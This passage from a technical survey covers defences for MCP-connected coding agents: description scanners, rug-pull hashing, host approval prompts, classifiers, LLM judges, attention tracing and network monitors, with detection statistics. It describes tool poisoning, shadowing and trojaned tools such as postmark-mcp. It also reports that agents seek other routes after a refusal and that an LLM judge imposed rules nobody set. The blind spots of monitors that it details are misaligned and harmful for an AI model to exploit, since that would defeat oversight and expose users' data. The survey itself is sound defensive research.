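| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like wording | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| Over 500 characters | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of these | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

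With the wording check alone, the scanner would have rejected the same 20 scenarios and flagged only six harmless descriptions.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server. A legitimate description may include instructions to use a different tool for text files, for example, but a poisoned one may also direct the model to another tool, and a simple pattern can't distinguish the two.

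The scanner missed 25 scenarios. In some, the instructions arrived outside the description, for instance in a tool result, which the scanner doesn't check. In others, they were in the description but didn't match the scanner's patterns for commands. More patterns would catch some of these, but would probably also cause more false alarms. The missed attacks weren't all weak, since at least one used a style of wording that agents in the study obeyed 66% of the time.

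A false positive rate of 7.2% sounds tolerable, but it works out at nearly one false alarm per server in this sample. Suppose that one description in every hundred is hostile and that the scanner catches 44.4% of those. (This is rough, because the 44.4% counts scenarios, which had about two descriptions each.) Among 10,000 descriptions it would flag about 44 hostile ones and 713 harmless ones:

$$\frac{44}{44 + 713} \approx 5.8\%$$

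So about 16 of every 17 alarms would be false. That may still be acceptable for a check that runs once per server, if a security engineer reviews the alarms. The check would be less useful for warning a developer in the middle of other work. The absence of a warning is also weak evidence that a server is safe.

### Running a tool to test a suspicion

Suspicious text may be harmless. For instance, a string that looks like a leaked password may be a placeholder that the server's author put in an example. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing scanners for stopping at such signals and describes a system that then tests some of them.

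FlowGuard first uses the meaning of a tool's text to decide which risks to investigate. It then gathers information about the server to narrow down the inputs to try. The test calls it generates fit the tool's argument schema, since a server would reject a malformed call before reaching the code being tested. After running a test, it checks whether the observed behaviour confirms the suspected risk, and it uses earlier tests to refine later ones.

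An and colleagues evaluated it on 1,880 runnable test cases in five categories of vulnerability. They report an F1 score of 0.879 for command injection, where an input makes the server run an unintended command, and 0.942 for file system access. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that the system flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

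If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.879 would mean that about 12% of the alarms were false and that the system missed about 12% of the real problems. F1 can't be compared directly with the 7.2% above, because it leaves out the harmless cases that the system correctly left alone.

FlowGuard was also up to 2.23 times as fast as existing scanners that run the tools. It reported 523 findings across 326 real servers.

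This approach is better at catching faults in a server's code than at catching tool poisoning. A poisoned description works by influencing the model, so the tool may work correctly when someone tests it. For risks in descriptions and returned text, FlowGuard still relies on analysing what the text means.

### Noticing a changed description

A rug pull, in which a server swaps a harmless description for a hostile one after approval, is much easier to detect, because software only has to notice that something changed:

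1. When the developer connects a new server, the checking program fetches its list of tools and shows the developer each description and argument schema.
2. If the developer approves, the program computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each entry and stores it. Changing even one letter of an entry gives a different hash.
3. Whenever the server sends its list again, the program computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones.
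4. If a hash matches, the tool is available as before. If it differs, the program withholds the new description from the model and asks the developer to approve it.

The program has to withhold the description from the model before asking the developer to approve it, because a description can influence the model as soon as it enters the context. Keeping a copy of the approved text also helps, because the developer will want to see what changed and nobody can reconstruct the text from its hash.

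Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this check but didn't test it. There is little to test because the check detects any edit to a field the hash covers. It also adds very little overhead. The frameworks they studied request the tool list at most once per session, so the hashes must be kept between sessions. None of those frameworks compares descriptions.

The check doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so a corrected typo raises the same alarm as an attack. It also misses descriptions that were malicious from the start and changes to a tool's code that leave its description the same.

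### mcp-context-protector

The security company Trail of Bits announced a working version of this check, mcp-context-protector, in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* in July 2025. The program is a wrapper that sits between the host and a server. It looks like an ordinary MCP server to the host, so it works with any host and server without changes to either.

Until the developer has reviewed a new server on the command line, the program prevents the model from calling the server's tools or even seeing their descriptions. The review covers the descriptions of tools and their arguments, and any general instructions the server supplies. The program also makes visible certain control characters that can hide text from someone reading in a terminal. Once the developer approves, the program saves the configuration in a local database.

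After that, if the server adds or changes a tool, the program withholds only that tool. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server.

Trail of Bits chose a wrapper over a one-time scan of an installation because the scan could miss an attack that arrives in a later update. An alternative proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, would have authors sign their tool definitions cryptographically. This would require changes to both hosts and servers, and a system for managing keys. A signature would also show only who wrote a description, so a hostile author could still sign a malicious one.

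The main weakness of mcp-context-protector is that it depends on careful human review. Some vendors update their servers every time the underlying product changes, and each update may require another review. Trail of Bits expects developers to grow careless or switch the wrapper off, and suggests that organisations with frequently changing servers have security engineers do the reviews centrally. The wrapper also doesn't have access to the whole conversation, so it can't check whether a call fits what the developer asked for.

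Since 24 November 2026, MCP servers have been able to supply skills, or packages of guidance, alongside their tools. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), these skills update with the server, and the feature, still in beta, is on by default for individual paid plans. Users have nothing separate to install, but new instructions can reach the model after the developer approved the server, and a program that fingerprinted only tool descriptions wouldn't detect them.

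### What hosts check and what they show

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, who attacked seven MCP hosts in November 2025, also audited the hosts' security features. To see how much of a call the developer could read, they registered tools with different numbers and lengths of arguments, triggered calls and took screenshots of the approval dialogs. Three of the features they rated bear on what happens before a call:

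| Host | Scans tool descriptions | Shows the call's arguments | Warns about risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | No | Partly | Yes |
| Claude Code | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cursor | No | Poorly | No |
| Cline | Partly | Fully | Yes |
| Continue | No | Partly | Partly |
| Gemini CLI | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Langflow | No | Poorly | Partly |

No host scanned tool descriptions systematically. Cline and Gemini CLI are rated "partly" for doing basic checks or spotting some obvious attacks. In the arguments column, "partly" means the developer had to scroll to see everything, and "poorly" means the host hid arguments, cut them off, or made the developer scroll a long way.

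Huang and colleagues assigned these ratings themselves, and the versions they tested are now a year old, so the table is a poor guide to choosing a host today. It does show that the features don't guarantee safety, because Cline had or shared the best rating in all three columns and still ran a remote script in their tests.

Other products show even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that ChatGPT Actions and, by default, the agent Manus asked users to allow an action without giving any context, so users had to guess. Claude Code's manual prompts show the raw command or call, which a programmer can often judge. But a short command can do much more than its text shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

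A developer who can read every argument in a tool call may still not know what led the agent to propose it. Agno, one of the frameworks in the July study, can require confirmation before a tool runs. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this confirmation checks the action but not the tool description that led to it.

### How often developers say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

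By itself, a high approval rate proves little. If 97% of the prompts were for harmless commands, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 97% of them. A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something substantial to read. (Plans also leave more room for disagreement than a command that lists files.)

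Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a special environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who approve prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

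The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose laptop holds the company's credentials. Anthropic also had a product to justify, because it was making an automatic classifier the default in place of manual approval. But even if the real figure were three times the reported 13.6%, manual approval would still miss most dangerous commands.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The most common type was access to the internet, external interfaces or connected tools (36%), which would include MCP calls. The least common was reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

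Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and get more prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

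Developers who inspected diffs (the exact changes to a file) less often approved reading secrets, running destructive commands and two other types of action without scrutiny.

Many developers avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports involving both. The paper argues that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything.

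*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because people may also approve out of habit or pressure to deliver. It notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do the task after a refusal. A developer who refuses one command may therefore be asked to approve a different one, and has to recognise that it serves the same purpose.

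### Fewer prompts, or better placed ones

Software can answer most of the approval prompts for the user. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions, including MCP calls. It blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers were shown. It reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not tool results, so instructions hidden in a result can't influence it directly.

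In earlier tests by Anthropic, automatic mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its *Choose a permission mode* now lists automatic mode as the default in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code.

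Another response is to interrupt the developer only for the calls that matter. On 24 November 2026, Anthropic made an MCP feature called Elicitation generally available in its products. It lets a server pause during a call to ask the user for confirmation or more information. AI in Testing Daily's *MCP Pauses, Router Prompt Leaks, and Dirty Workspace Benchmarks* (2026) gives the examples of deleting a GitHub repository and removing a service from Railway, a hosting platform. Developers are more likely to read a prompt that appears only before actions like these than yet another request to run a test.

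*MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* (Smith, 2026) describes the feature as a way for tool developers to require approval. This works well when a server's developer is honest and knows which operations are dangerous. A hostile server's developer has no reason to require approval, and no request appears if the agent does the damage through its shell, as in the attack through Sentry's error log. The pause for approval can prevent damage to the repository, but it comes too late to prevent data exposure because the server has already received the call's arguments.

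To keep data from leaving, the host has to request the user's approval before it sends the call. Developers can write a rule that makes Claude Code request approval for a particular tool, and the rule applies even in the mode that skips nearly every other approval prompt.

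## What does inspecting calls and results catch?

A gateway or host can inspect each call's arguments before sending them and each result before passing it to the model. The check may use fixed rules, a classifier trained on examples of attacks, or a second language model. Another method examines the agent's own model as it writes the call. Detection rates in published tests range from under 10% to over 99%, but much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

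MCP doesn't require any such inspection. *Governed MCP* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't require a host to run a safety check before a tool call, and Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes an open-source toolkit the company built to add one. A developer therefore gets whatever inspection the host's maker or the developer's employer has added, which may be none.

### Rules for arguments, results and destinations

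The simplest rule is a text pattern. A gateway can search a call's arguments for the names of files that usually hold credentials, for destructive commands, or for strings shaped like an access key. It can search results too. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends blanking out card numbers and health information that accidentally appear in results, and sending an alert when a response is unusually large, because somebody may be extracting data in bulk.

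Pattern matching raises few false alarms but misses many attacks. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a proxy that first runs six pattern detectors over each message, looking for content such as shell commands, database injection and sensitive file paths. This stage took under two milliseconds and 97.7% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 38.9% of the attacks. The low catch rate was partly deliberate, because the original keywords had missed few attacks but flagged many harmless samples. The researchers therefore made the patterns stricter and relied on slower checks to catch the rest.

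A rule can also list what the agent is allowed to do, and then nobody has to predict what an attack will look like. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, built a system that writes such a list for each task:

1. Before the agent calls any tool, the model drafts rules from the user's request, naming the tools, folders and internet addresses that the task needs.
2. The user reviews the draft and can edit it. An organisation can add permanent bans, for example on opening private SSH keys, which override anything in the draft.
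3. Before each call, the program replaces any recognisable secret in the arguments with a marker. It then compares the tool or command, the file path and the destination with the rules. It blocks anything forbidden and asks the user about anything that the rules don't mention.
4. When the result comes back, the program removes recognisable secrets again before the model reads it.

If a developer asks for a summary of the open bug reports, the rules might allow calls only to the issue tracker. An instruction hidden in a report to upload a private key would then fail, however persuasive it was. Drafting the rules is safe only if the context doesn't yet contain an attacker's text, so the program has to keep tool descriptions away from the model while the model drafts them.

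The redaction in steps 3 and 4 also helps when nobody is attacking, because it can remove a password that a colleague pasted into a bug report. It depends on patterns, though, so it works better for keys with a standard prefix than for a customer's home address.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models in OpenClaw, an agent framework. ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks prevented from 62.1% to 89.5% on the MCPTox benchmark, and from 75.9% to 94.2% on MCP Security Bench, another collection of attacks through MCP tools. These figures include attacks that the models resisted by themselves. The choice of model mattered about as much as the defence. With no added protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 prevented 90.2% of the MCPTox attacks, more than any of the other four models did with ClawGuard.

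ClawGuard had much less room to improve resistance to published attacks through web pages and documents, because all five models already resisted at least 92.8% of them. Zhao and colleagues think models more easily recognise a suspicious instruction in outside content than one that looks like part of a tool's normal operation.

Nobody answered approval requests during these tests, and the system denied them all. Claude Code users approve nearly every request, so ClawGuard would probably prevent fewer attacks for a typical developer. It would also interrupt that developer whenever the drafted rules left out something the task needed.

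Rules like these do little against an attack that stays within them. If the task requires sending an email, the rules must allow the email tool, and a rule about internet addresses won't catch a wrong recipient.

Coding agents are also harder to monitor because software often can't work out what a shell command will do. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that stops any call whose effect it can't determine from its rules. In tests, it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, of which 2,728 (47%) were general shell commands. The tests included finance and telecoms tasks, where an agent may seldom need a shell. In *EPISTEME*'s recordings of coding agents, more than half of all tool calls were shell commands. A strict rule would therefore interrupt the work constantly, while a loose one would let most commands through.

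### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples what attacks look like, so it can recognise an attack for which nobody wrote a pattern. The second stage of MCP-Guard is a classifier that converts a message's text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to estimate the probability that the message is malicious.

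The classifier's accuracy was 65.4% with a general-purpose embedding model. After Xing and colleagues trained the model on their own collection of attacks, accuracy rose to 96.0%, and the classifier caught 93.5% of the attacks. Their published figures imply a false positive rate of about 2%, compared with about 0.6% for the patterns.

Jailbreak instructions make up 96.8% of the 70,448 samples in the training collection, while 326 samples are prompt injections and 147 are attempts at data exfiltration. Xing and colleagues expanded the collection with GPT-4 and selected 5,258 samples for their experiments. If that selection has a similar mix, the 96.0% result mostly measures how well the classifier recognises jailbreaks.

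### What a classifier needs to read

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) examines which parts of a session reveal an attack. Its main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In the attacked sessions, an adversary changed the arguments of tool calls, the results or, in 82% of cases, both.

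Some of Zavrak's classifiers received only metadata: each tool's name, the length of its result and a number computed from its arguments. Others received the content of the arguments and results as embeddings. Every classifier scored each session, and a higher score meant an attack was more likely.

Zavrak compares them mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the share of attacked sessions flagged and the share of benign sessions flagged both rise as someone lowers the score needed to raise an alarm. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one (a tie counts as half):

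$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{attacked}} > s_{\text{benign}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{attacked}} = s_{\text{benign}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5, and a classifier that ranks every attacked session above every benign one gets 1. These are some of the results for content:

| Classifier | AUROC | Attacked sessions flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, a neural network that uses links between calls | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
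| Neural network without those links | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GraphSAGE, another network that uses links | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

Detection from metadata alone reached an AUROC of only about 0.64. The attacks in this data set mostly changed the contents of calls and results, which a list of tool names doesn't show. Companies that follow OpenTelemetry's default and leave arguments and results out of their logs therefore lack most of what a detector needs.

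Once a classifier had the content, a complicated design didn't help much. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did as well as the best neural network. Random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, did better than any of the networks. These two have almost the same AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. But a company has to pick one threshold, and at the one Zavrak used, random forest flagged nearly three times as many benign sessions as XGBoost.

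Zavrak also found that the usual way of testing inflates scores. Researchers often divide sessions between training and test sets at random, so the same tasks appear in both, and a classifier can score well by memorizing which tools each task uses. With a random split, the metadata result rose from 0.640 to 0.898, and the content result for the same kind of network rose from 0.891 to 0.992. Zavrak's main results therefore come from tests on tasks absent from the training data, which is closer to the conditions a detector would work in.

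### How far to trust the 0.975

All the attacked sessions came from a single model, glm-4-flash, while the benign ones came from eight, so a classifier that reads content might partly learn to recognise how glm-4-flash writes. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify that model among the benign sessions (AUROC 0.41), but the check didn't cover content, where a difference in style would show. The data set has too few benign sessions from glm-4-flash to test on that model alone.

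Attacked sessions also outnumber benign ones by more than six to one, whereas any company would see mostly benign sessions. This doesn't bias AUROC, but it leaves few benign sessions for estimating the false positive rate. A fifth of the benign sessions is about 120, so a false positive rate of 7.1% means eight or nine sessions. The imbalance also inflates any measure that depends on the proportion of attacks. At XGBoost's rates, nearly 99% of its alarms on this data would be correct, largely because most of the sessions were attacks.

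The results were much weaker on ATBench, a set of 999 usable sessions split almost evenly between safe and unsafe. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that flagged 61.3% of the attacks and 21.1% of the benign sessions. ATBench's sessions are short, typically two or three calls, and its attacks are subtler. Zavrak got 0.986 on combined data sets, but many of the extra benign sessions came from a different agent framework, so the classifiers may have learned to tell the sources apart.

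Detection also depended on what the attacker changed. In one test with GraphSAGE, the classifier caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 21 of 57 (36.8%) that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path or identifier with another hardly changes the meaning of a call. Shadowing can also change a call this little, when the agent sends an ordinary email to the wrong person.

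Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it has ended, so it suits audits and investigations and can't stop a call.

### A second model as judge

A language model acting as a judge can consider whether a call fits the user's request, which is often unclear from the call alone. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two defences in a simulated retail business. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the arguments, the current database and earlier tool results. It needs no language model at the time of the call, but it can miss a violation that is evident only in the conversation. Policy-Guard has a language model judge calls using the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for each tool. If the judge hits an error, Policy-Guard lets the call proceed, which keeps the business running but leaves it unprotected until someone fixes the fault.

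Judges make mistakes that fixed rules don't. *LEANGUARD* examined 88 customer-service episodes that a judge had flagged even though the rules had allowed every call. In some, the judge was wrong, for example when it objected to 18 activations of phone roaming even though the simulator had reported that the line was abroad. In others, it imposed requirements that weren't in the rules, such as collecting all of a customer's items before making an exchange.

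The judge's accuracy probably depends a lot on how much information it receives. Xing and colleagues gave theirs the tool's name and arguments but not the user's request, so it had to guess the call's purpose. Eight language models used alone averaged 71.1% accuracy and took about 0.9 seconds per check. They ranged from a very small version of Qwen 2.5 to GPT-4o-mini, so current models might do considerably better.

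Adding these judges to MCP-Guard's patterns and classifier made the system catch more attacks but also raised many more false alarms:

| Stages used | Attacks caught | Accuracy | False positive rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 38.9% | 74.6% | 0.6% |
| Patterns and classifier | About 94% | 95.9% | 3% |
| Patterns, classifier and judge | 98.5% | 89.6% | 16% |

The last column and the "about 94%" follow from the published accuracy, precision and F1, assuming every stage faced the same mix of samples. Xing and colleagues describe the judge as a last resort for messages that the classifier gives a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. If the judge had seen only those few messages, it could hardly have caused so many false alarms, so it probably handled a larger share of the messages in the tests.

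Zhao and colleagues also tried two defences that compare a call with the user's request. Task Shield extracts the user's instructions and blocks any action that doesn't contribute to them. It prevented 80% of the MCPTox attacks on average, compared with 62.1% with no defence and 89.5% with ClawGuard. MELON, which prevented 70%, runs the agent again with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same call, something else in its context must have prompted it. Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild both defences to work in OpenClaw, so the original versions might do better.

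A judge that reads injected text may also follow instructions in it, so the judge in Claude Code's automatic mode doesn't see tool results. This protects the judge from text injected there, but it also removes evidence the judge could use.

Any checker that inspects each field separately can miss instructions spread across several fields, as The Hacker News (2026) reported in August. MCIP-Guardian, one of the defences that Rostamzadeh and colleagues surveyed, records who sent each piece of information, who received it, whom it concerns and on what terms it was shared. A model then assesses whether a call is appropriate given the whole exchange.

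### Looking at the model's attention

*MindGuard*, which traces a call back to the tool descriptions that influenced it, relies on a difference between ordinary and poisoned calls. In an ordinary call, the model's attention goes mainly to the user's request and the description of the tool it is calling. In a poisoned call, the description of some other tool attracts strong attention, and the user's request gets little. MindGuard measures the influence $I$ of each tool description on the call, after filtering out tokens that attract attention whatever they say. In principle, a call is safe if

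$$I(T_i, \text{call}) \leq \theta \quad \text{for every malicious tool } T_i$$

where $\theta$ is a chosen limit. Nobody knows in advance which tools are malicious, so in practice MindGuard looks for any uncalled tool with unusually high influence.

In tests, MindGuard reached 94–99% average precision and identified the right tool 95–100% of the time. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, so the share could differ at the threshold a company chose. Each check took under a second and didn't require the model to generate any more text.

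MindGuard covers only poisoned descriptions that cause the agent to call a legitimate tool. It excludes calls to the poisoned tool itself, on the grounds that a hostile server normally lacks permission to do anything dangerous and that ordinary permission systems can handle it. This is a large omission, because about half of the successful attacks in the July 2026 framework study put the attacker's address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools. In Invariant Labs' test on Cursor, MindGuard would presumably have flagged the agent opening the SSH key, but the later call that sent the key to the hostile server is outside its scope.

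Legitimate descriptions that mention another tool might cause false alarms, as they did for the description scanner. The method needs the model's attention weights, so the researchers expect mainly the companies that run large commercial models to offer it to customers.

### Detection rates that can't be ranked

MTGuard, a monitor published in July 2026, inspects a call's arguments, observes what the tool does and checks the result. According to Promptfoo's *Incomplete MCP Tool-Call Attack Detection*, it flagged 116 of 240 unsafe tool calls (48.3%), while the better of the existing methods tested flagged 20 (8.3%). The unsafe calls came from 99 cases in which an attacker had compromised a server's data, tampered with how the host ran calls, or supplied malicious material through the user.

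The agents operated web browsers or analysed financial data, so the result may not carry over to coding. MTGuard also recorded its verdicts without blocking any calls, and some alarms came after the harm was done. The 48.3% therefore measures detection, and the share of calls that MTGuard would have blocked in time is lower.

*Securing the Tool Layer* (Yergattikar, 2026) reports results that look far better for ShieldMCP, which examines the structure of each call and response and tries to determine whether the intent behind it is legitimate. Across five models, ShieldMCP cut the success rate of tool poisoning from 74% to under 9%, and the success rate of injection through tool results from 47% to under 6%. It typically added less than 120 milliseconds to a call.

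It is tempting to conclude that ShieldMCP stops nearly nine in ten attacks while MTGuard notices only half. But the two studies count different things, and so do the others:

| System | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| MTGuard | 48.3% | Unsafe calls flagged, some of them too late |
| ShieldMCP | 74% to under 9%, and 47% to under 6% | Attacks that succeeded, before and after adding the defence |
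| ClawGuard | 62.1% to 89.5% | MCPTox attacks prevented, by the model or the defence |
| MCP-Guard | 98.5% | Malicious text samples flagged |
| Zavrak's XGBoost classifier | 92.7% | Attacked sessions flagged after they ended |
| MindGuard | 94–99% | Average precision for calls influenced by a poisoned description |

An attack may need several unsafe calls, and blocking one of them can be enough to defeat it. MTGuard's cases averaged 2.4 unsafe calls each, so it may have flagged at least one call in well over half of the cases. Alternatively, it may have flagged every call in some cases and none in the rest.

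How much a defence can reduce successful attacks also depends on how often the agent obeys them without it. The agents ShieldMCP protected had obeyed 74% of poisoned tools, so there was room for a large reduction. With a model like Claude Fable 5, which acted on 0.4% of the attacks in the July framework study, the same defence could make almost no difference to the success rate.

A defense can also easily achieve a low attack success rate by blocking useful work. A gateway that blocked every call would reduce the rate to zero. Comparing defenses therefore requires the false positive rate, or the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes, measured in the same test as the attacks.

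Some of the tests are very small. *ToolGuardian* (2026), another system of security rules for MCP tools, was tested with 16 tools and 20 scenarios, so one different outcome would move its overall result by five percentage points. A fair ranking would require running all these systems on the same agents, attacks and harmless tasks.

### When attacks are rare

As with description scanning, most alarms will be false if real attacks are rare enough. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions in a month and attackers get into 5 of them. The company has a detector that flags 90% of attacked sessions and 1% of harmless ones:

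$$5 \times 0.90 = 4.5 \text{ true alarms} \qquad 9{,}995 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about one alarm in 23 is real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, the month's alarms take a little over two working days, which may be worth it to find four or five attacks. But if the detector blocks automatically, it also interrupts about 100 developers who were doing nothing wrong, and some of them will look for a way to turn it off.

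At the error rates of Zavrak's best classifier, the same company would get about 710 false alarms and between four and five true ones. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045% for half of the alarms to be real.

A slower check on flagged calls can reduce the burden. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code compares every call with a plan of the task and sends only the calls that don't fit to a reasoning model. In the invented example, a second check that dismissed 95% of the false alarms and none of the true ones would leave about five false alarms and five true ones. The second check would do less well if it made the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when both see the same limited information.

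False positive rates may also be higher in practice than on a benchmark. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) tested a program that looks for agents' false claims about what they have done, a different task from detecting attacks. The program flagged 10.2% of harmless cases on a fixed benchmark and 38.2% (13 of 34) on live MCP traffic with faults that the researcher had deliberately introduced. It caught about the same share of real problems in both tests. The exact live rate is uncertain because there were so few harmless cases, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

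A company would therefore have to measure the false positive rate on its own agents' sessions, and confirming a low rate takes many sessions. If a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ harmless sessions, the true rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.045% would take about 6,700 harmless sessions with no false alarms, eleven times the 605 in Zavrak's main data set.

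## What if the tool's own code takes the data?

A gateway can inspect every call and result and still miss data theft, because a server's code can do things that appear in neither. Suppose a developer asks an agent to email a colleague. The agent writes a correct call, the server sends the email, and the result confirms it. If the server's code also sends a copy to a stranger, neither the call nor the result shows it.

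A tool like this is a trojaned tool. Yuan and colleagues, who built the network detector ShieldNet, define one by comparing it with an honest original. Call the honest tool $t_0$ and the trojaned version $t$. Both have the same interface $I$ (the name, description and schemas), and both return the same output $O$ for every input $x$:

$$I(t) = I(t_0), \qquad O(t, x) = O(t_0, x) \text{ for every } x$$

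The only difference is that $t$ also does something harmful when it runs.

Tool poisoning works only if the model reads the attacker's text and obeys it. A scanner can look for that text, and a resistant model can ignore it. A trojaned tool takes the data through its own code, without giving the model any malicious instructions, so the most resistant model in the July 2026 framework study would call a trojaned email tool as readily as the least resistant one. The approval prompt doesn't help either, because it shows exactly the call the developer wanted.

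### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, someone copied the code of its official MCP server and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark had not put its own server on npm and had nothing to do with the package. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied outgoing emails to the attacker's address.

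The security company Koi discovered this when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour and its researchers read the code. They contacted the developer, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working.

The code of version 1.0.18, published in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), left little for a user to notice. The email tool had no argument for blind copies, and its success message named only the recipient that the model had chosen. The added blind-copy address went to Postmark in the same request as the email, so the developer's machine made no unusual connection. Postmark then delivered the copy, including any attachments. Koi and Snyk told users to check their email logs, where the evidence was.

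In version 1.0.18, the added line affects only the ordinary sending tool, not the one for emails based on a template, although Koi wrote that the package copied every email. Koi also describes a developer who earned people's trust over 15 good versions, but Snyk's timeline dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, which left little time to build trust. People more likely trusted the package because of Postmark's name.

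Nobody has published a count of stolen emails. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 a day by assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, each by a different organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 downloads in total, so the weekly figure includes nearly all the downloads the package ever had. Downloads also include repeat installations and automated builds, so the number of victims could be far below the 300 organisations Koi assumed.

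A trojan may take data before an agent calls any tool. In June 2026, a public database of malicious packages listed one that impersonated the official MCP server for PostgreSQL. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), the package sent out the name of the developer's machine during installation.

### How ShieldNet reads network traffic

Most trojans that steal data have to send it somewhere, and ShieldNet looks for signs of this in the machine's network traffic:

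1. A proxy on the developer's machine decrypts web traffic while another program records the raw packets.
2. Software turns the packets into a list of events, such as looking up a domain name or opening an encrypted connection. Each event has a time, a type, a sender, a receiver and a few technical details.
3. The software inserts the decrypted web requests and responses into the list at the times they occurred.
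4. It writes each event as a line of text and passes the list to a small language model, which answers "benign" or names a type of attack.

To train and test this model, Yuan and colleagues took 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools and had a coding agent insert malicious code based on 29 attack types from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. Some of these attacks steal data, while others search the local network or signal to an attacker's server. They kept only malicious versions that produced visible network activity, which left 24,756 malicious versions and 1,224 benign ones. They trained ShieldNet on 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109.

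One trojan was in a tool that gives the current time. The tool returned the right time but also read configuration data from a device on the network. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was given the traffic but classified the session as harmless because the user had asked for the time and received it, while ShieldNet identified the attack.

The table shows some of the results. The share of trojaned tools flagged follows from the published false positive rate and balanced accuracy:

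| Detector | What it reads | Trojaned tools flagged | Benign tools flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Tool descriptions and other metadata | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.028 |
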